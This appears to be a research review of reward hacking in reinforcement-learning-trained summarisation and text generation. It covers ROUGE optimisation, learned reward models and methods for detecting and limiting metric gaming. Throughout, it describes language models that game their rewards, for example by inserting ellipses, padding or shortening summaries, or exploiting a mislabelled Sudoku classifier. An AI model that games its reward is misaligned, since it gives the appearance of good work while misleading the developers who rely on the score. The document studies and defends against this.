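*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a stricter definition of reward hacking. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a base policy, and the trained policy must have a lower true reward than that base policy. With the cross-entropy model as the base, training on ROUGE alone counts as hacking, but training on the mixed objective does not.

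### Ratings of individual summaries

In training, ROUGE has to score a good summary of an article higher than a worse summary of the same article. This is harder than ranking systems by their average scores over thousands of articles. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) tested whether it does this on 2,500 summaries of 500 CNN/Daily Mail articles. Each article had two summaries from See and colleagues' models, two from Paulus and colleagues' cross-entropy and mixed models, and the reference summary.

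Böhm and colleagues found that the correlation between a summary's score and its average human rating was 0.30 for ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L and 0.28 for ROUGE-2. They counted a summary as good if its rating was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 and among the top two for its article. Only 39% of the summaries that scored as good on ROUGE-1 met this standard, and 57% of the summaries that met it did not score as good on ROUGE-1.

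The ratings came from *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018). Disagreement among raters probably explains little of the low correlation. In that study, the variance between raters was about as large as the variance between summaries, but each summary had five raters, so a perfect metric would have reached a correlation of about 0.91.

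Chaganty and colleagues asked raters about language quality (fluency, redundancy and overall quality) and left the choice of content to future work. Lin designed ROUGE to measure content, so a correlation of 0.3 with these ratings is little evidence of how well it does that. The correlation still matters for training, because a model trained only on ROUGE gets hardly any other signal about its language.

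Chaganty and colleagues also checked ROUGE-L on 1,455 short answers to questions, where raters could judge whether an answer was correct:

| | ROUGE-L above 0.5 | ROUGE-L below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 285 | 815 |
| Incorrect | 19 | 336 |

Most of the metric's errors were low scores for correct answers. Only 19 of the 304 high-scoring answers were wrong, so a high score was a fairly reliable sign of a correct answer. But a policy trained on ROUGE-L learns to produce whatever gets a high score, so the 19 wrong answers are a problem if they share a feature that the policy can learn.

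Optimising a metric can fail to improve summaries even without reinforcement learning. Chaganty and colleagues cite a 2008 analysis of the Document Understanding Conference, where summarisation systems came to match human-written summaries on ROUGE but hardly improved in human evaluations.

### The same extractor with a learned reward

Böhm and colleagues used the ratings to train a replacement for ROUGE. Their reward model reads the article and the summary, without the reference, and outputs a number *r*. For two summaries of the same article, it converts the difference into a probability that people prefer the first:

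$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

If the first summary scores 1 and the second scores 0, the predicted probability that people rate the first higher is 0.73. Training raises this probability for pairs in which people rated the first summary higher. On summaries held out from training, the best version's scores had a correlation of 0.53 with people's ratings.

They then trained Chen and Bansal's extractor with this reward and kept the abstractor the same, so only the choice of sentences could change. Three people rated summaries of 20 articles for content, conciseness, grammar and faithfulness to the article.

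| Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Average rating | Articles where rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 40.9 | 17.8 | 38.5 | 1.75 | 3 |
| Learned | 39.2 | 17.4 | 37.5 | 2.20 | 15 |

Training on the learned reward instead of ROUGE lowered every ROUGE score but raised the human rating. The difference in human ratings is statistically significant even with only 20 articles. Some of it may come from repetition, which occurred in six summaries from the model trained on ROUGE and two from the other model.

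But the experiment changed more than the metric. Böhm and colleagues replaced the position-matched rewards with the change in the learned score, which penalises repetition if the learned score does. They also made their extractor stop once the summary reached 1.2 times the reference's length, about the average length of the original system's summaries. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better credit assignment or from the length limit. A third run that rewarded the change in ROUGE, with the same length limit, would have isolated the effect of the metric.

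The human evaluation did not include the extractor before reinforcement learning. The result therefore shows that a learned reward worked better than ROUGE, but not whether the ROUGE reward made the summaries worse.

### Selecting harder on ROUGE

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, measured how summary quality changes as summaries are optimised more strongly for a metric. They used Reddit posts that included a short summary by the poster, and trained reward models on about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries.

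The simplest method Stiennon and colleagues used is best-of-*N*. A model trained with cross-entropy writes *N* summaries of a post, the program keeps the one with the highest score, and people compare it with the reference. The summariser gets no further training. A larger *N* means stronger optimisation. The researchers tried values of *N* up to 2,048, scoring summaries with ROUGE and with three reward models.

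Choosing the summary with the highest ROUGE score from *N* samples did not consistently improve quality. Human preference peaked at a smaller *N* than with the reward models, and at a substantially lower level. Stiennon and colleagues add that quality seemed to decline much faster under ROUGE with too much optimisation.

This test gave ROUGE an advantage, because the program could pick the candidate closest to the human-written reference, which a deployed system would not have. The reference also limits what ROUGE can achieve, since a summary with perfect scores would be practically identical to it and readers would have no reason to prefer the summary. A reward model can give a higher score to a summary that is better than the reference, and Stiennon and colleagues' raters did prefer summaries from models trained with such a reward to the references.

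The reference summaries in CNN/Daily Mail also set a low ceiling on quality. On a seven-point scale, Stiennon and colleagues' raters gave the first three sentences of an article 6.23 and the reference 5.54. The opening sentences were about 50% longer, but they still scored slightly higher, at 5.68, after adjusting for length. Of 20 references that raters scored far below the opening, 13 left out a key point, often because the journalist assumed that readers had seen the headline, and ten contained information that was not in the article. A model rewarded for overlap with such references learns to omit key points and add unsupported information.

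ROUGE also becomes less informative as summaries improve. Stiennon and colleagues took pairs of summaries by the same model and checked how often people preferred the one with the higher ROUGE score, which would be half the time if ROUGE were no better than guessing.

| How the better summary is chosen | Smaller supervised model | Larger supervised model |
|---|---|---|
| The longer one | 54% | 57% |
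| Higher ROUGE score | 58% | 57% |
| Larger reward model | 71% | 70% |
| Another human rater | 69% | 71% |

ROUGE was hardly better at predicting which of two summaries people preferred than choosing the longer one. When both summaries came from the model trained on human feedback, ROUGE's agreement with people fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

Reward models can be hacked too. Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies with PPO against an early reward model, varying the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a strong penalty, the summaries improved. As the penalty weakened, the quality predicted by the reward model kept rising, but people preferred the summaries less often, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with people's choices.

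### ROUGE-trained systems that people rated well

Some models trained on ROUGE did well with human judges. Paulus and colleagues' mixed model is the most useful case because the raters also scored the same model without reinforcement learning, and scored it slightly lower. The human evaluations of REFRESH and of Chen and Bansal's system, described earlier, were also favourable, but neither included the same system before reinforcement learning.

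Böhm and colleagues ran a human evaluation comparing REFRESH, Chen and Bansal's extractor without its abstractor, and their own extractor trained on the learned reward. Five people rated summaries of 30 articles on a scale of 1 to 3.

| Extractor | Reward | ROUGE-1 | Average tokens | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Böhm and colleagues | Learned | 39.6 | 85.6 | 2.52 |
| REFRESH | ROUGE | 40.0 | 83.4 | 2.27 |
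| Chen and Bansal | ROUGE | 41.5 | 94.5 | 1.66 |

Ranking the systems by human rating reverses their ranking by ROUGE-1. Böhm and colleagues attribute the higher ROUGE score of Chen and Bansal's system to its longer summaries, and note that four of its 30 summaries contained redundant sentences. Those four had an average rating of 1.2, so leaving them out would raise the system's average only to about 1.7. Redundancy therefore explains little of the difference in ratings between this system and REFRESH.

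Both of these systems trained on ROUGE, and the gap between them is larger than the gap between REFRESH and the extractor with the learned reward, so how a system uses the reward evidently matters as well. REFRESH trains only on short, preselected extracts, which gives it few ways to exploit the metric. A bonus for choosing any of the first three sentences also helped Böhm and colleagues' own extractor, and they set the size of that bonus after checking sample summaries by hand.

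These results show that training on ROUGE does not always make summaries worse. They also fit the earlier argument that extraction limits the damage by keeping sentences whole.

### Tests on newer language models

Nobody seems to have repeated Paulus and colleagues' human comparison with a recent language model. The closest recent experiment is about answers to open-ended questions and instructions. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with four rewards to train two small models, Qwen2.5-Instruct with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The rewards were ROUGE-L, BERTScore and the scores from two reward models. PrefBERT, their own small model, compares an answer with a reference and predicts a quality rating. The other is a larger general-purpose model that doesn't use references. GPT-4 then rated the answers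 to about 3,300 test prompts from 1 to 5.

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.21 | 3.59 |
| GRPO with ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 |
| GRPO with BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 |
| GRPO with PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 |
| GRPO with the larger reward model | 3.79 | 3.99 |
| Cross-entropy on the references | 2.57 | 2.59 |

Training on ROUGE-L made both models worse. The share of answers that GPT-4 rated 4 or higher fell from 39% to 9% for the smaller model and from 53% to 41% for the larger. If we treat those ratings as the true reward, this is reward hacking even under the stricter definition.

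The last row suggests that the references are one reason, since imitating them directly also lowered the ratings, by a full point for the larger model. Some references were Reddit comments and others came from an older language model, and GPT-4 would probably have rated many of them below what the Qwen models already wrote. If so, rewarding overlap with them would make a good model's writing worse. But PrefBERT also uses the references, and training on it raised the ratings, so a reference can help if the reward does more than compare words or word vectors.

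This evidence is limited because Li, Chang and colleagues were proposing a rival to ROUGE and relied on GPT-4 for their comparison with the starting models. But they report that human raters preferred answers from models trained on PrefBERT to answers from models trained on the traditional metrics. They also found that the larger reward model encouraged long-winded answers, which GPT-4 tends to overrate.

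Model judges may also be biased against text that resembles human writing. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) tested nine language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters as judges of summaries. The judges preferred their own summaries more strongly when those summaries overlapped less with the human-written ones. The study did not test models of GPT-4's size, but if GPT-4 has a similar bias, it may underrate models that ROUGE training has pushed towards human wording.

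Overlap rewards may also work better with better references. *BLEUBERI* (2025) reports that BLEU agrees with human preferences nearly as well as leading reward models do when strong language models write the references.

### Wrong metric, too much optimisation or unstable training

The bad results have three possible explanations, which call for different remedies. ROUGE may reward the wrong things, it may work in moderation but have been optimised too strongly, or the training itself may be faulty.

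If ROUGE is at fault, a different reward should give better results under the same training. Li, Chang and colleagues' experiment shows this most clearly, because only the reward changed between their GRPO runs. Böhm and colleagues' result also supports this, but they used a new rule for assigning credit as well. Stiennon and colleagues' best-of-N test used each metric to select from the same model's summaries, and selecting with the reward models still gave better summaries.

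If too much optimisation is the problem, summary quality would rise at first and then fall as optimisation increases. Stiennon and colleagues observed this with both ROUGE and a reward model, so a better metric delays the problem but does not remove it. Paulus and colleagues published ratings only for finished models, so less ROUGE training might have improved the summaries.

Unstable training is the weakest of the three explanations. It would normally keep the reward from rising, but Paulus and colleagues' ROUGE-trained model gained 3.6 points on the metric it was trained on. Best-of-N does not train the summariser further, so unstable updates cannot explain why selecting by ROUGE worked poorly. Stiennon and colleagues also found that, at the same average reward, summaries from best-of-N and PPO were about equally good.

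Poor credit assignment may still have contributed to the broken endings. Every word in a sampled summary gets the same advantage, so a summary that opens well can score higher than the greedy one even if it ends in fragments. The update then makes those fragments more likely too. Rare contexts late in a summary may not get enough samples for these errors to average out.

Either explanation could account for the mixed objective's success, because adding cross-entropy both supplies information about fluent language that ROUGE lacks and keeps the model closer to its starting point. A simple experiment could separate these effects by training on ROUGE alone, stopping when ROUGE-L reaches the mixed model's 36.90, and asking people to compare the two models' summaries. If the summaries are equally readable, the main problem was too much optimisation. If the mixed model's are still more readable,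 cross-entropy was supplying something that ROUGE does not measure.

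## Detecting and limiting metric gaming

A developer who trains a summariser on ROUGE can't tell from a rising reward alone whether the summaries are improving. To check, the developer should set aside a few hundred validation articles and keep the starting model's summaries of them before training, then save copies of the model (checkpoints) at regular intervals during training. An auditor needs the same material, because the finished model alone isn't enough to determine when its summaries began to deteriorate.

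The automatic checks below take little time, so a developer can run them on every checkpoint. None of them proves gaming by itself, because each warning sign also has causes other than gaming. Having people compare summaries takes longer but is the best way to settle doubtful cases.

### Metrics left out of the reward

A developer should track at least one metric that the reward does not include. If the rewarded metric keeps rising while an unrewarded one stalls or falls, as METEOR did for Chen and Bansal's extractor, the model may be gaming the reward.

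*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a case of reward gaming in Chinese–English translation. The reward came from a model trained on expert annotations to predict whether each token was free of errors. The experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses ("...") as error-free, so an ellipsis earned almost the maximum reward. During reinforcement learning, the share of translations with an ellipsis rose above three-quarters. The reward increased, but BLEU never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 for a model trained with cross-entropy alone.

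A fall in another metric can also be harmless, for example if it only reflects shorter summaries or good paraphrases. Agreement between metrics can mislead too, since Mu and Lim's fragments scored well on several. The most useful extra metric is one that works differently from the reward, for example by comparing the summary with the article instead of the reference.

Counting words and short phrases can reveal what a model is exploiting. In *BLEUBERI*, 27% of one model's answers began with "Certainly!" after training on BLEU, although fewer than 1% of the training references contained the phrase. The reward is therefore unlikely to have favoured it, and *BLEUBERI* suggests that training amplified a habit from pretraining. A developer can test whether a phrase raises the reward by deleting it from the outputs and scoring them again. If the reward drops sharply and the meaning stays the same,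 the model is probably gaming the metric.

### Summary length

Plotting the lengths of all summaries can reveal problems that the average hides. If many summaries reach the maximum length, as they did when Paulus and colleagues rewarded ROUGE-2, this suggests that the model is padding or cannot stop. Rewards for accuracy tend to make summaries too short, because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. Pang and colleagues trained a summariser using the output of a faithfulness classifier as a reward. The classifier's training data contained no summaries shorter than seven tokens, and more than 90% of the summariser's outputs had two tokens or fewer.

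Shorter summaries can also be better. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained a model whose summaries shrank from 21.7 to 17.7 tokens, and raters found them more concise and more informative about the main points.

To separate the two cases, a developer can cut the summaries from both checkpoints to the same number of words and score them again. Another option, used by Sun and colleagues, is to divide each score by the score of random sentences of the same length. If the gain disappears, the model has mostly learned which length scores well.

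### Copied and new phrases

Coverage is the share of a summary's words that also occur in the article. Density is roughly the average length of the passages copied from the article, and novelty measures how many of the summary's phrases do not appear in it. Copying becomes suspicious when coverage and density exceed those of both the starting model and the reference summaries, especially if most of the copied text comes from the opening of the article.

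Training on ROUGE does not always increase copying. Fu, Xiong and Dong (2022), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Text Summarization*, compared versions of the language model BART on CNN/Daily Mail. The novelty score was 14 after cross-entropy training and 26 after reinforcement learning with ROUGE, compared with 78 for the reference summaries. Coverage stayed at about 99%.

Higher coverage may also mean that the model invents less. In Roit and colleagues' experiment, coverage rose from 69% to 75% while density stayed low, so the model used more of the article's words without copying long passages. High novelty doesn't guarantee good paraphrasing either, since it can come from cutting words, as it probably did in Chen and Bansal's system. Someone therefore has to read a sample of the summaries to interpret these metrics.

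### Factual consistency

An entailment classifier estimates the probability that one text follows from another, so it can flag claims in a summary that the article does not support. If ROUGE rises while the share of supported summaries falls, the summarisation model may be producing false statements that share words with the reference, as in the summary about Jenson Button.

Unsupported claims in the summaries may also come from the references. Roit and colleagues used XSum, a collection of BBC articles in which the introductory sentence serves as the summary of the rest. Their raters found that the article fully supported only 24% of these references. Cross-entropy training on such references also teaches a model to add unsupported claims, so a useful control is to continue that training for as many steps as the reinforcement learning run.

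Classifiers also make mistakes. The one in this study accepted 95% of the best model's summaries, but raters accepted only 57%. The raters rejected a summary for any small deviation, but many of the errors were real additions, such as names and job titles not in the article. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that an entailment metric sometimes scored summaries that copied the first paragraph of a source higher than human-written ones.

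If a classifier supplies the reward, checking for metric gaming requires a different one. Roit and colleagues also reported a question-answering score, which rose from 41 to 55, so at least part of the gain was not specific to the classifier used in training.

### Blind comparison of checkpoints

In a blind comparison, raters see an article with one summary from the starting model and one from a later checkpoint, in random order and without labels. Raters should not be able to recognise a model by its typical style, so *BLEUBERI* removed openings such as "Certainly!" before its human evaluation.

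Asking judges separate questions about a summary is more informative than asking for one overall verdict. Roit and colleagues asked whether each summary was comprehensible, supported by the article, informative about its main points, and concise. Judges should not be asked how similar a summary is to the reference, because that tests imitation, which is close to what ROUGE already measures. Fu and colleagues put this question to three judges, who chose the new model's summary 56% of the time. Any two judges agreed on only 57% of the pairs, whereas random choices would give 50%.

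If raters have no preference, chance alone can move the result of 100 independent comparisons about ten percentage points either way, and the result of 400 about five. Small differences between neighbouring checkpoints are therefore weak evidence of a real difference in quality, and comparing a few widely spaced checkpoints is better.

In Stiennon and colleagues' tests, people's preference for the trained model rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. When this happens, the developer should go back to the checkpoint that people liked best. A preference that falls from the start suggests a wrong reward, a programming error or a learning rate that is too high. Raters who like longer summaries can also produce a false trend, so the developer should compare summary lengths.

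A language model judge can narrow down the checkpoints that people need to read, but it should compare each pair of summaries in both orders, because the order can affect its choice. When Li, Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to compare summaries of scientific papers from their starting model and a fine-tuned one, it chose the starting model's summary 89 times out of 100 when that summary came first and 71 times when it came second.

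### A penalty on divergence from the starting model

Several safeguards keep the model close to one that already writes well. Paulus and colleagues mixed in cross-entropy, and Chen and Bansal froze the abstractor. The most common safeguard today is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Write π₀ for the starting model, *R* for the reward and β for the strength of the penalty. Training then maximises

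$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where *x* is the article and *y* the summary. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence. If the policy makes a summary twice as likely as the starting model did, the logarithm is 0.69, and with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.069, or about seven ROUGE points.

The policy that maximises this objective has a simple form:

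$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose two summaries are equally likely at the start, and one scores ten ROUGE points more because it copies the opening of the article. With β = 0.1, the best policy makes that summary *e*¹ ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the other, and with β = 0.02, *e*⁵ ≈ 148 times as likely.

ROUGE lies between 0 and 1, so with β = 0.1 training can raise one summary's probability relative to another's by at most a factor of *e*¹⁰, about 22,000. A string of fragments that was initially 10²⁰ times less likely than a normal summary will still almost never appear. The penalty therefore protects well against broken text but only weakly against faults the starting model already has, such as copying the opening or adding a surplus sentence.

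Roit and colleagues combined such a penalty with a reward for entailment. They used an actor-critic method in which both the policy and the critic started from a supervised summariser with 11 billion parameters. The policy received the logarithm of the classifier's entailment probability at the end of the summary, with weight 1 − α, and the penalty at every token, with weight α. Three people rated each of 100 summaries per model:

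| Model | ROUGE-1 | Supported by the article | Covers the main points | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 45.3 | 27% | 62% | 35% |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.2 | 44.8 | 39% | 71% | 45% |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.1 | 41.8 | 57% | 78% | 61% |

The model with the weaker penalty had the lowest ROUGE score but the best ratings, and nearly all its summaries remained comprehensible. The two trained models also used different sampling temperatures, which affect how varied the summaries are, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference. Still, a strong penalty clearly limits useful changes as well as harmful ones.

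A penalty does not always prevent gaming. When Roit and colleagues trained a model with 220 million parameters in the same way, its summaries shrank to half the length of the references. Pang and colleagues trained a translation model on BLEURT, a learned quality metric, and its long translations became repetitive even with a large β. They also cite Gao and colleagues (2022), who found that a larger coefficient does not improve the best trade-off between quality and divergence. If that holds for summaries, stopping training early may work about as well as raising the coefficient.

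The penalty requires keeping the starting model in memory and running it on every sampled summary. The developer also has to choose β using a measure other than the reward, because selecting for reward would always favour a weak penalty. The stop action in an extractor like Chen and Bansal's is not pretrained, so a penalty would keep the extractor close to its untrained stopping behaviour unless the developer trains that action first.

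### Rewarding more than overlap

Another approach is to add rewards for qualities that ROUGE ignores. Wu and Hu (2018), in *Learning to Extract Coherent Summary via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for RNES, the extractor that Dong and colleagues later compared with BanditSum. A separate network gives each pair of sentences a coherence score between −1 and 1. It learns from triples of a sentence, a sentence that fits after it, and one that does not, and its loss is zero only when the better continuation scores at least one point higher. The total reward for an extracted summary *G* is

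$$\text{ROUGE}(G) + \lambda \sum_{(A,B)} \text{Coh}(A,B)$$

where the sum covers each pair of neighbouring sentences in the summary. The extractor receives the coherence score as soon as it picks a sentence, and ROUGE at the end.

Wu and Hu report the best ROUGE scores on CNN/Daily Mail at the time and describe the summaries as more coherent and readable in a qualitative evaluation. But their formula adds up the coherence scores instead of averaging them, so an unnecessary sentence can raise the reward even if it lowers ROUGE, as with Chen and Bansal's sentence rewards. With λ = 0.1, a sentence with a coherence of 0.8 would raise the reward even if it lowered ROUGE by seven points.

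Pasunuru and Bansal (2018) combined a ROUGE reward, to measure whether the summary contains the important information, with an entailment reward. According to Roit and colleagues, both rewards compare the summary with the reference. The entailment reward is therefore only as reliable as the reference, which is why Roit and colleagues compare the summary with the article instead.

Even a reward for accuracy can encourage a model to leave things out. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose classification changed during training, mostly from unsupported to supported. In 27, the model had dropped a detail, such as the grounds for an arrest. In 13, it had replaced a specific detail with a broader one, for example changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth".

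Every combination needs weights, and poor weights can undo the benefit. Fu and colleagues rewarded ROUGE-L, novelty, coverage and the ratio of summary length to article length. With equal weights, a large BART model scored 41.5 on ROUGE-1, below both the cross-entropy model (44.2) and the model trained on ROUGE alone (44.8). They then learned the weights from the references by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. The weight $\phi_j$ of component $C_j$ changes in proportion to

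$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{references}}[C_j] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[C_j]$$

The weight on novelty rises when the references have more new phrases than the model's summaries, and the weight on coverage falls when the references copy fewer words from the article than the summaries do. Training alternates between updating these weights and updating the summariser. ROUGE-1 rose to 46.1, and the smaller BART model's novelty score rose from 26 to 59.

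This method removes the need to set weights by hand but does not reduce the dependence on references. A reference always gets a perfect ROUGE score against itself, so the weight on ROUGE can only rise under this formula. The method trains a model to resemble the references more fully, including their faults.

Li, Xu and colleagues reward overlap in topics instead of words. A language model with 7 billion parameters extracts short topic phrases from each source article and from the summary, and a second model turns each phrase into a vector. Coverage is the average similarity between each source topic and the closest summary topic. Precision is the average similarity between each summary topic and the closest source topic. The reward is the harmonic mean of coverage and precision.

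A small model with half a billion parameters was trained using GRPO. In early trials the summaries grew to up to five times the target length, so a second reward penalises deviations from that target. On the news collection Multi-News, ROUGE-1 was 39.6 with the topic reward, 41.4 with a ROUGE reward and 43.5 with both, compared with 43.2 for cross-entropy training.

GPT-4.1 chose the summaries from the combined reward over those from cross-entropy training in 71 to 78 of 100 comparisons, depending on the order of the summaries. But it did not compare them with summaries from the ROUGE reward alone, so the experiment does not show that the topic reward limits ROUGE gaming. Human raters scored only the topic phrases, although two of the researchers read 200 summaries to look for gaming and found no excessive repetition of topic words.

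### When one reward crowds out another

A weighted sum is the usual way to combine rewards, but the reward that varies most between samples can dominate the sum. Suppose fluency and consistency are independent, with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.02 across sampled summaries. With equal weights, their sum has a correlation of 0.98 with fluency and 0.20 with consistency. GRPO standardises only the sum, so its advantages mostly reflect fluency. Li, Xu and colleagues counter this by dividing each reward's weight by that reward's standard deviation.

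Equal scales do not solve the whole problem, because a sum still lets a large gain in one quality pay for a loss in another. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization*, replace the sum with a product. For each quality *k*, they measure how far summary *i* is above the worst summary in its GRPO group, and multiply these margins. With their default settings, the reward is

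$$r_i = \prod_{k} \min\left(0.99,\; r_i^k - \min_j r_j^k + 0.1\right)$$

The added 0.1 keeps the product above zero. If each quality is one side of a box, the product is the box's volume, which is why the method is called hypervolume optimisation.

In the following invented group, summary A is very fluent but has the lowest consistency:

| Summary | Fluency | Consistency | Sum | Advantage from sum | Product | Advantage from product |
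|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.35 × 0.10 = 0.035 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 1.54 | 0.66 | 0.20 × 0.24 = 0.048 | 1.08 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.30 | −1.41 | 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.010 | −1.33 |

The sum slightly favours A, while the product clearly favours B. In a product, raising a margin from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the reward, but raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 increases the reward by only 25%, so improving the weakest quality raises the reward most. However, the margins are relative, so if every summary in a group is equally inconsistent, consistency has no effect on the advantages.

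Song and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to improve four scores from UniEval, an automatic evaluator. On BillSum, a collection of American legislation, GRPO with a weighted sum of the scores as its reward raised fluency from 0.820 to 0.912 but lowered consistency from 0.843 to 0.823. The hypervolume reward, which uses a product instead of a sum, raised fluency to 0.939 and consistency to 0.853. On CNN/Daily Mail, the average of the four scores was 0.879 before training, 0.922 with the weighted sum and 0.943 with the hypervolume reward.

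These gains are weak evidence of better summaries. UniEval supplied both the reward and the evaluation scores, and Song and colleagues report no human ratings. The product balanced UniEval's scores better, but the model may have achieved this partly by gaming UniEval.

The researchers also had to add a length reward, because training on UniEval alone made the summaries collapse in length. This reward compares the ratio of article length to summary length with the average ratio for human summaries. If that average is 14, a summary of half the normal length scores 0.57, one of twice the normal length scores 0.84, and a copy of the entire article still scores 0.60. The length reward therefore discourages overly short summaries much more than padded ones.

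### Learned rewards and how models game them

Böhm et al. and Stiennon et al. got better summaries by replacing ROUGE with a reward learned from human judgements. But a learned reward has its own weaknesses, which are harder to predict than those of ROUGE. Pang et al. identify three sources: systematic mistakes by annotators, accidental correlations in the annotated examples, and kinds of text the examples do not cover. The ellipses came from an accidental correlation, and the two-token summaries came from a gap in the examples.

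An experiment with Sudoku puzzles, where a program can check every answer, demonstrated the effect of annotation mistakes. A model had to complete a partly filled grid, and a classifier trained on a million examples judged whether the result was valid. In 0.05% of the examples, an invalid grid was labelled as valid, and all of these grids ended in 7. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on test data. After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the model's grids ended in 7, and fewer than 15% were valid. When a model was instead trained with cross-entropy on the positive examples, including the mislabelled ones, 75% of its grids were valid.

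A reward model with high accuracy on a fixed test set can still fail during training, because training moves the policy towards the cases that the reward model gets wrong. Pang and colleagues aimed to show that this can happen, not to estimate how often it does. For their Sudoku experiments, they chose the penalty strength that gave the highest reward. Before training, a developer can at least test a reward model on empty summaries, repeated sentences, fragments and copied openings.

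The most direct remedy is to collect human ratings of the latest checkpoint's outputs, retrain the reward model on them, and repeat. This corrects the reward model's errors as training exposes them, but people have to rate new summaries in every round. Training can also penalise outputs that a classifier recognises as machine-written, much as Li, Bing and Lam did. Pang and colleagues expect this to catch obvious faults, though such classifiers are difficult to use well in training.

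### Overlap rewards with better references

*BLEUBERI* makes the best recent case for overlap rewards, although it tested BLEU on instruction following, not summarisation. With one reference answer from each of five strong language models, BLEU agreed with people's choice between two answers 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% and 77.6% for two reward models and 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer.

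The quality of the references strongly affected agreement with people. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave more than 72% agreement, while one from a small Qwen model gave 60.9%, below the length rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a strong model, but its references were about 4.5 times as long as the answers, and agreement fell to 69.5%. When Claude wrote the reference, ROUGE-L agreed with people about as well as BLEU did.

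The researchers then used GRPO to train three models on the 5,000 prompts where the starting model's BLEU score was lowest. The references came from an existing dataset, and people had written nearly half of them. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks, judged by a version of GPT-4.1.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
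| GRPO with a random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO with a reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Cross-entropy, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Cross-entropy, same number of steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

The random reward serves the same purpose as Choshen and colleagues' constant reward. It barely helped the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one worse, so the gains from BLEU come from the metric itself. BLEU also takes far less computation than a reward model. But cross-entropy training on the same references for as many steps did as well as BLEU or better, so it is unclear what reinforcement learning added.

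Two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote them. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as that of the model trained with a reward model in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%. Ties count in BLEU's favour, so the second co-author strictly preferred the other model's answer in 47.5% of pairs. There was no sign of the collapse that Paulus and colleagues' raters saw, but the evaluation is too small to show that the two rewards are equally good.

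References that work for evaluation do not always work for training. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts, the 7-billion-parameter model scored an average of 42.4 when trained on Claude's references but 34.6 when trained on Gemini's, hardly better than with no training.

These results seem to conflict with those of Li, Chang and colleagues, whose Qwen models got worse when trained on ROUGE-L. The two studies used different metrics and references, but the difference in starting models may matter more. Li, Chang and colleagues started from models that already followed instructions well. *BLEUBERI* started from models with little or no instruction tuning, which had more to learn from the references.

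Before training, a developer can check whether the references are good enough by asking people to compare them with the starting model's summaries. If people prefer the model's summaries, raising the ROUGE score is unlikely to improve them, and the developer needs new references or a different reward.
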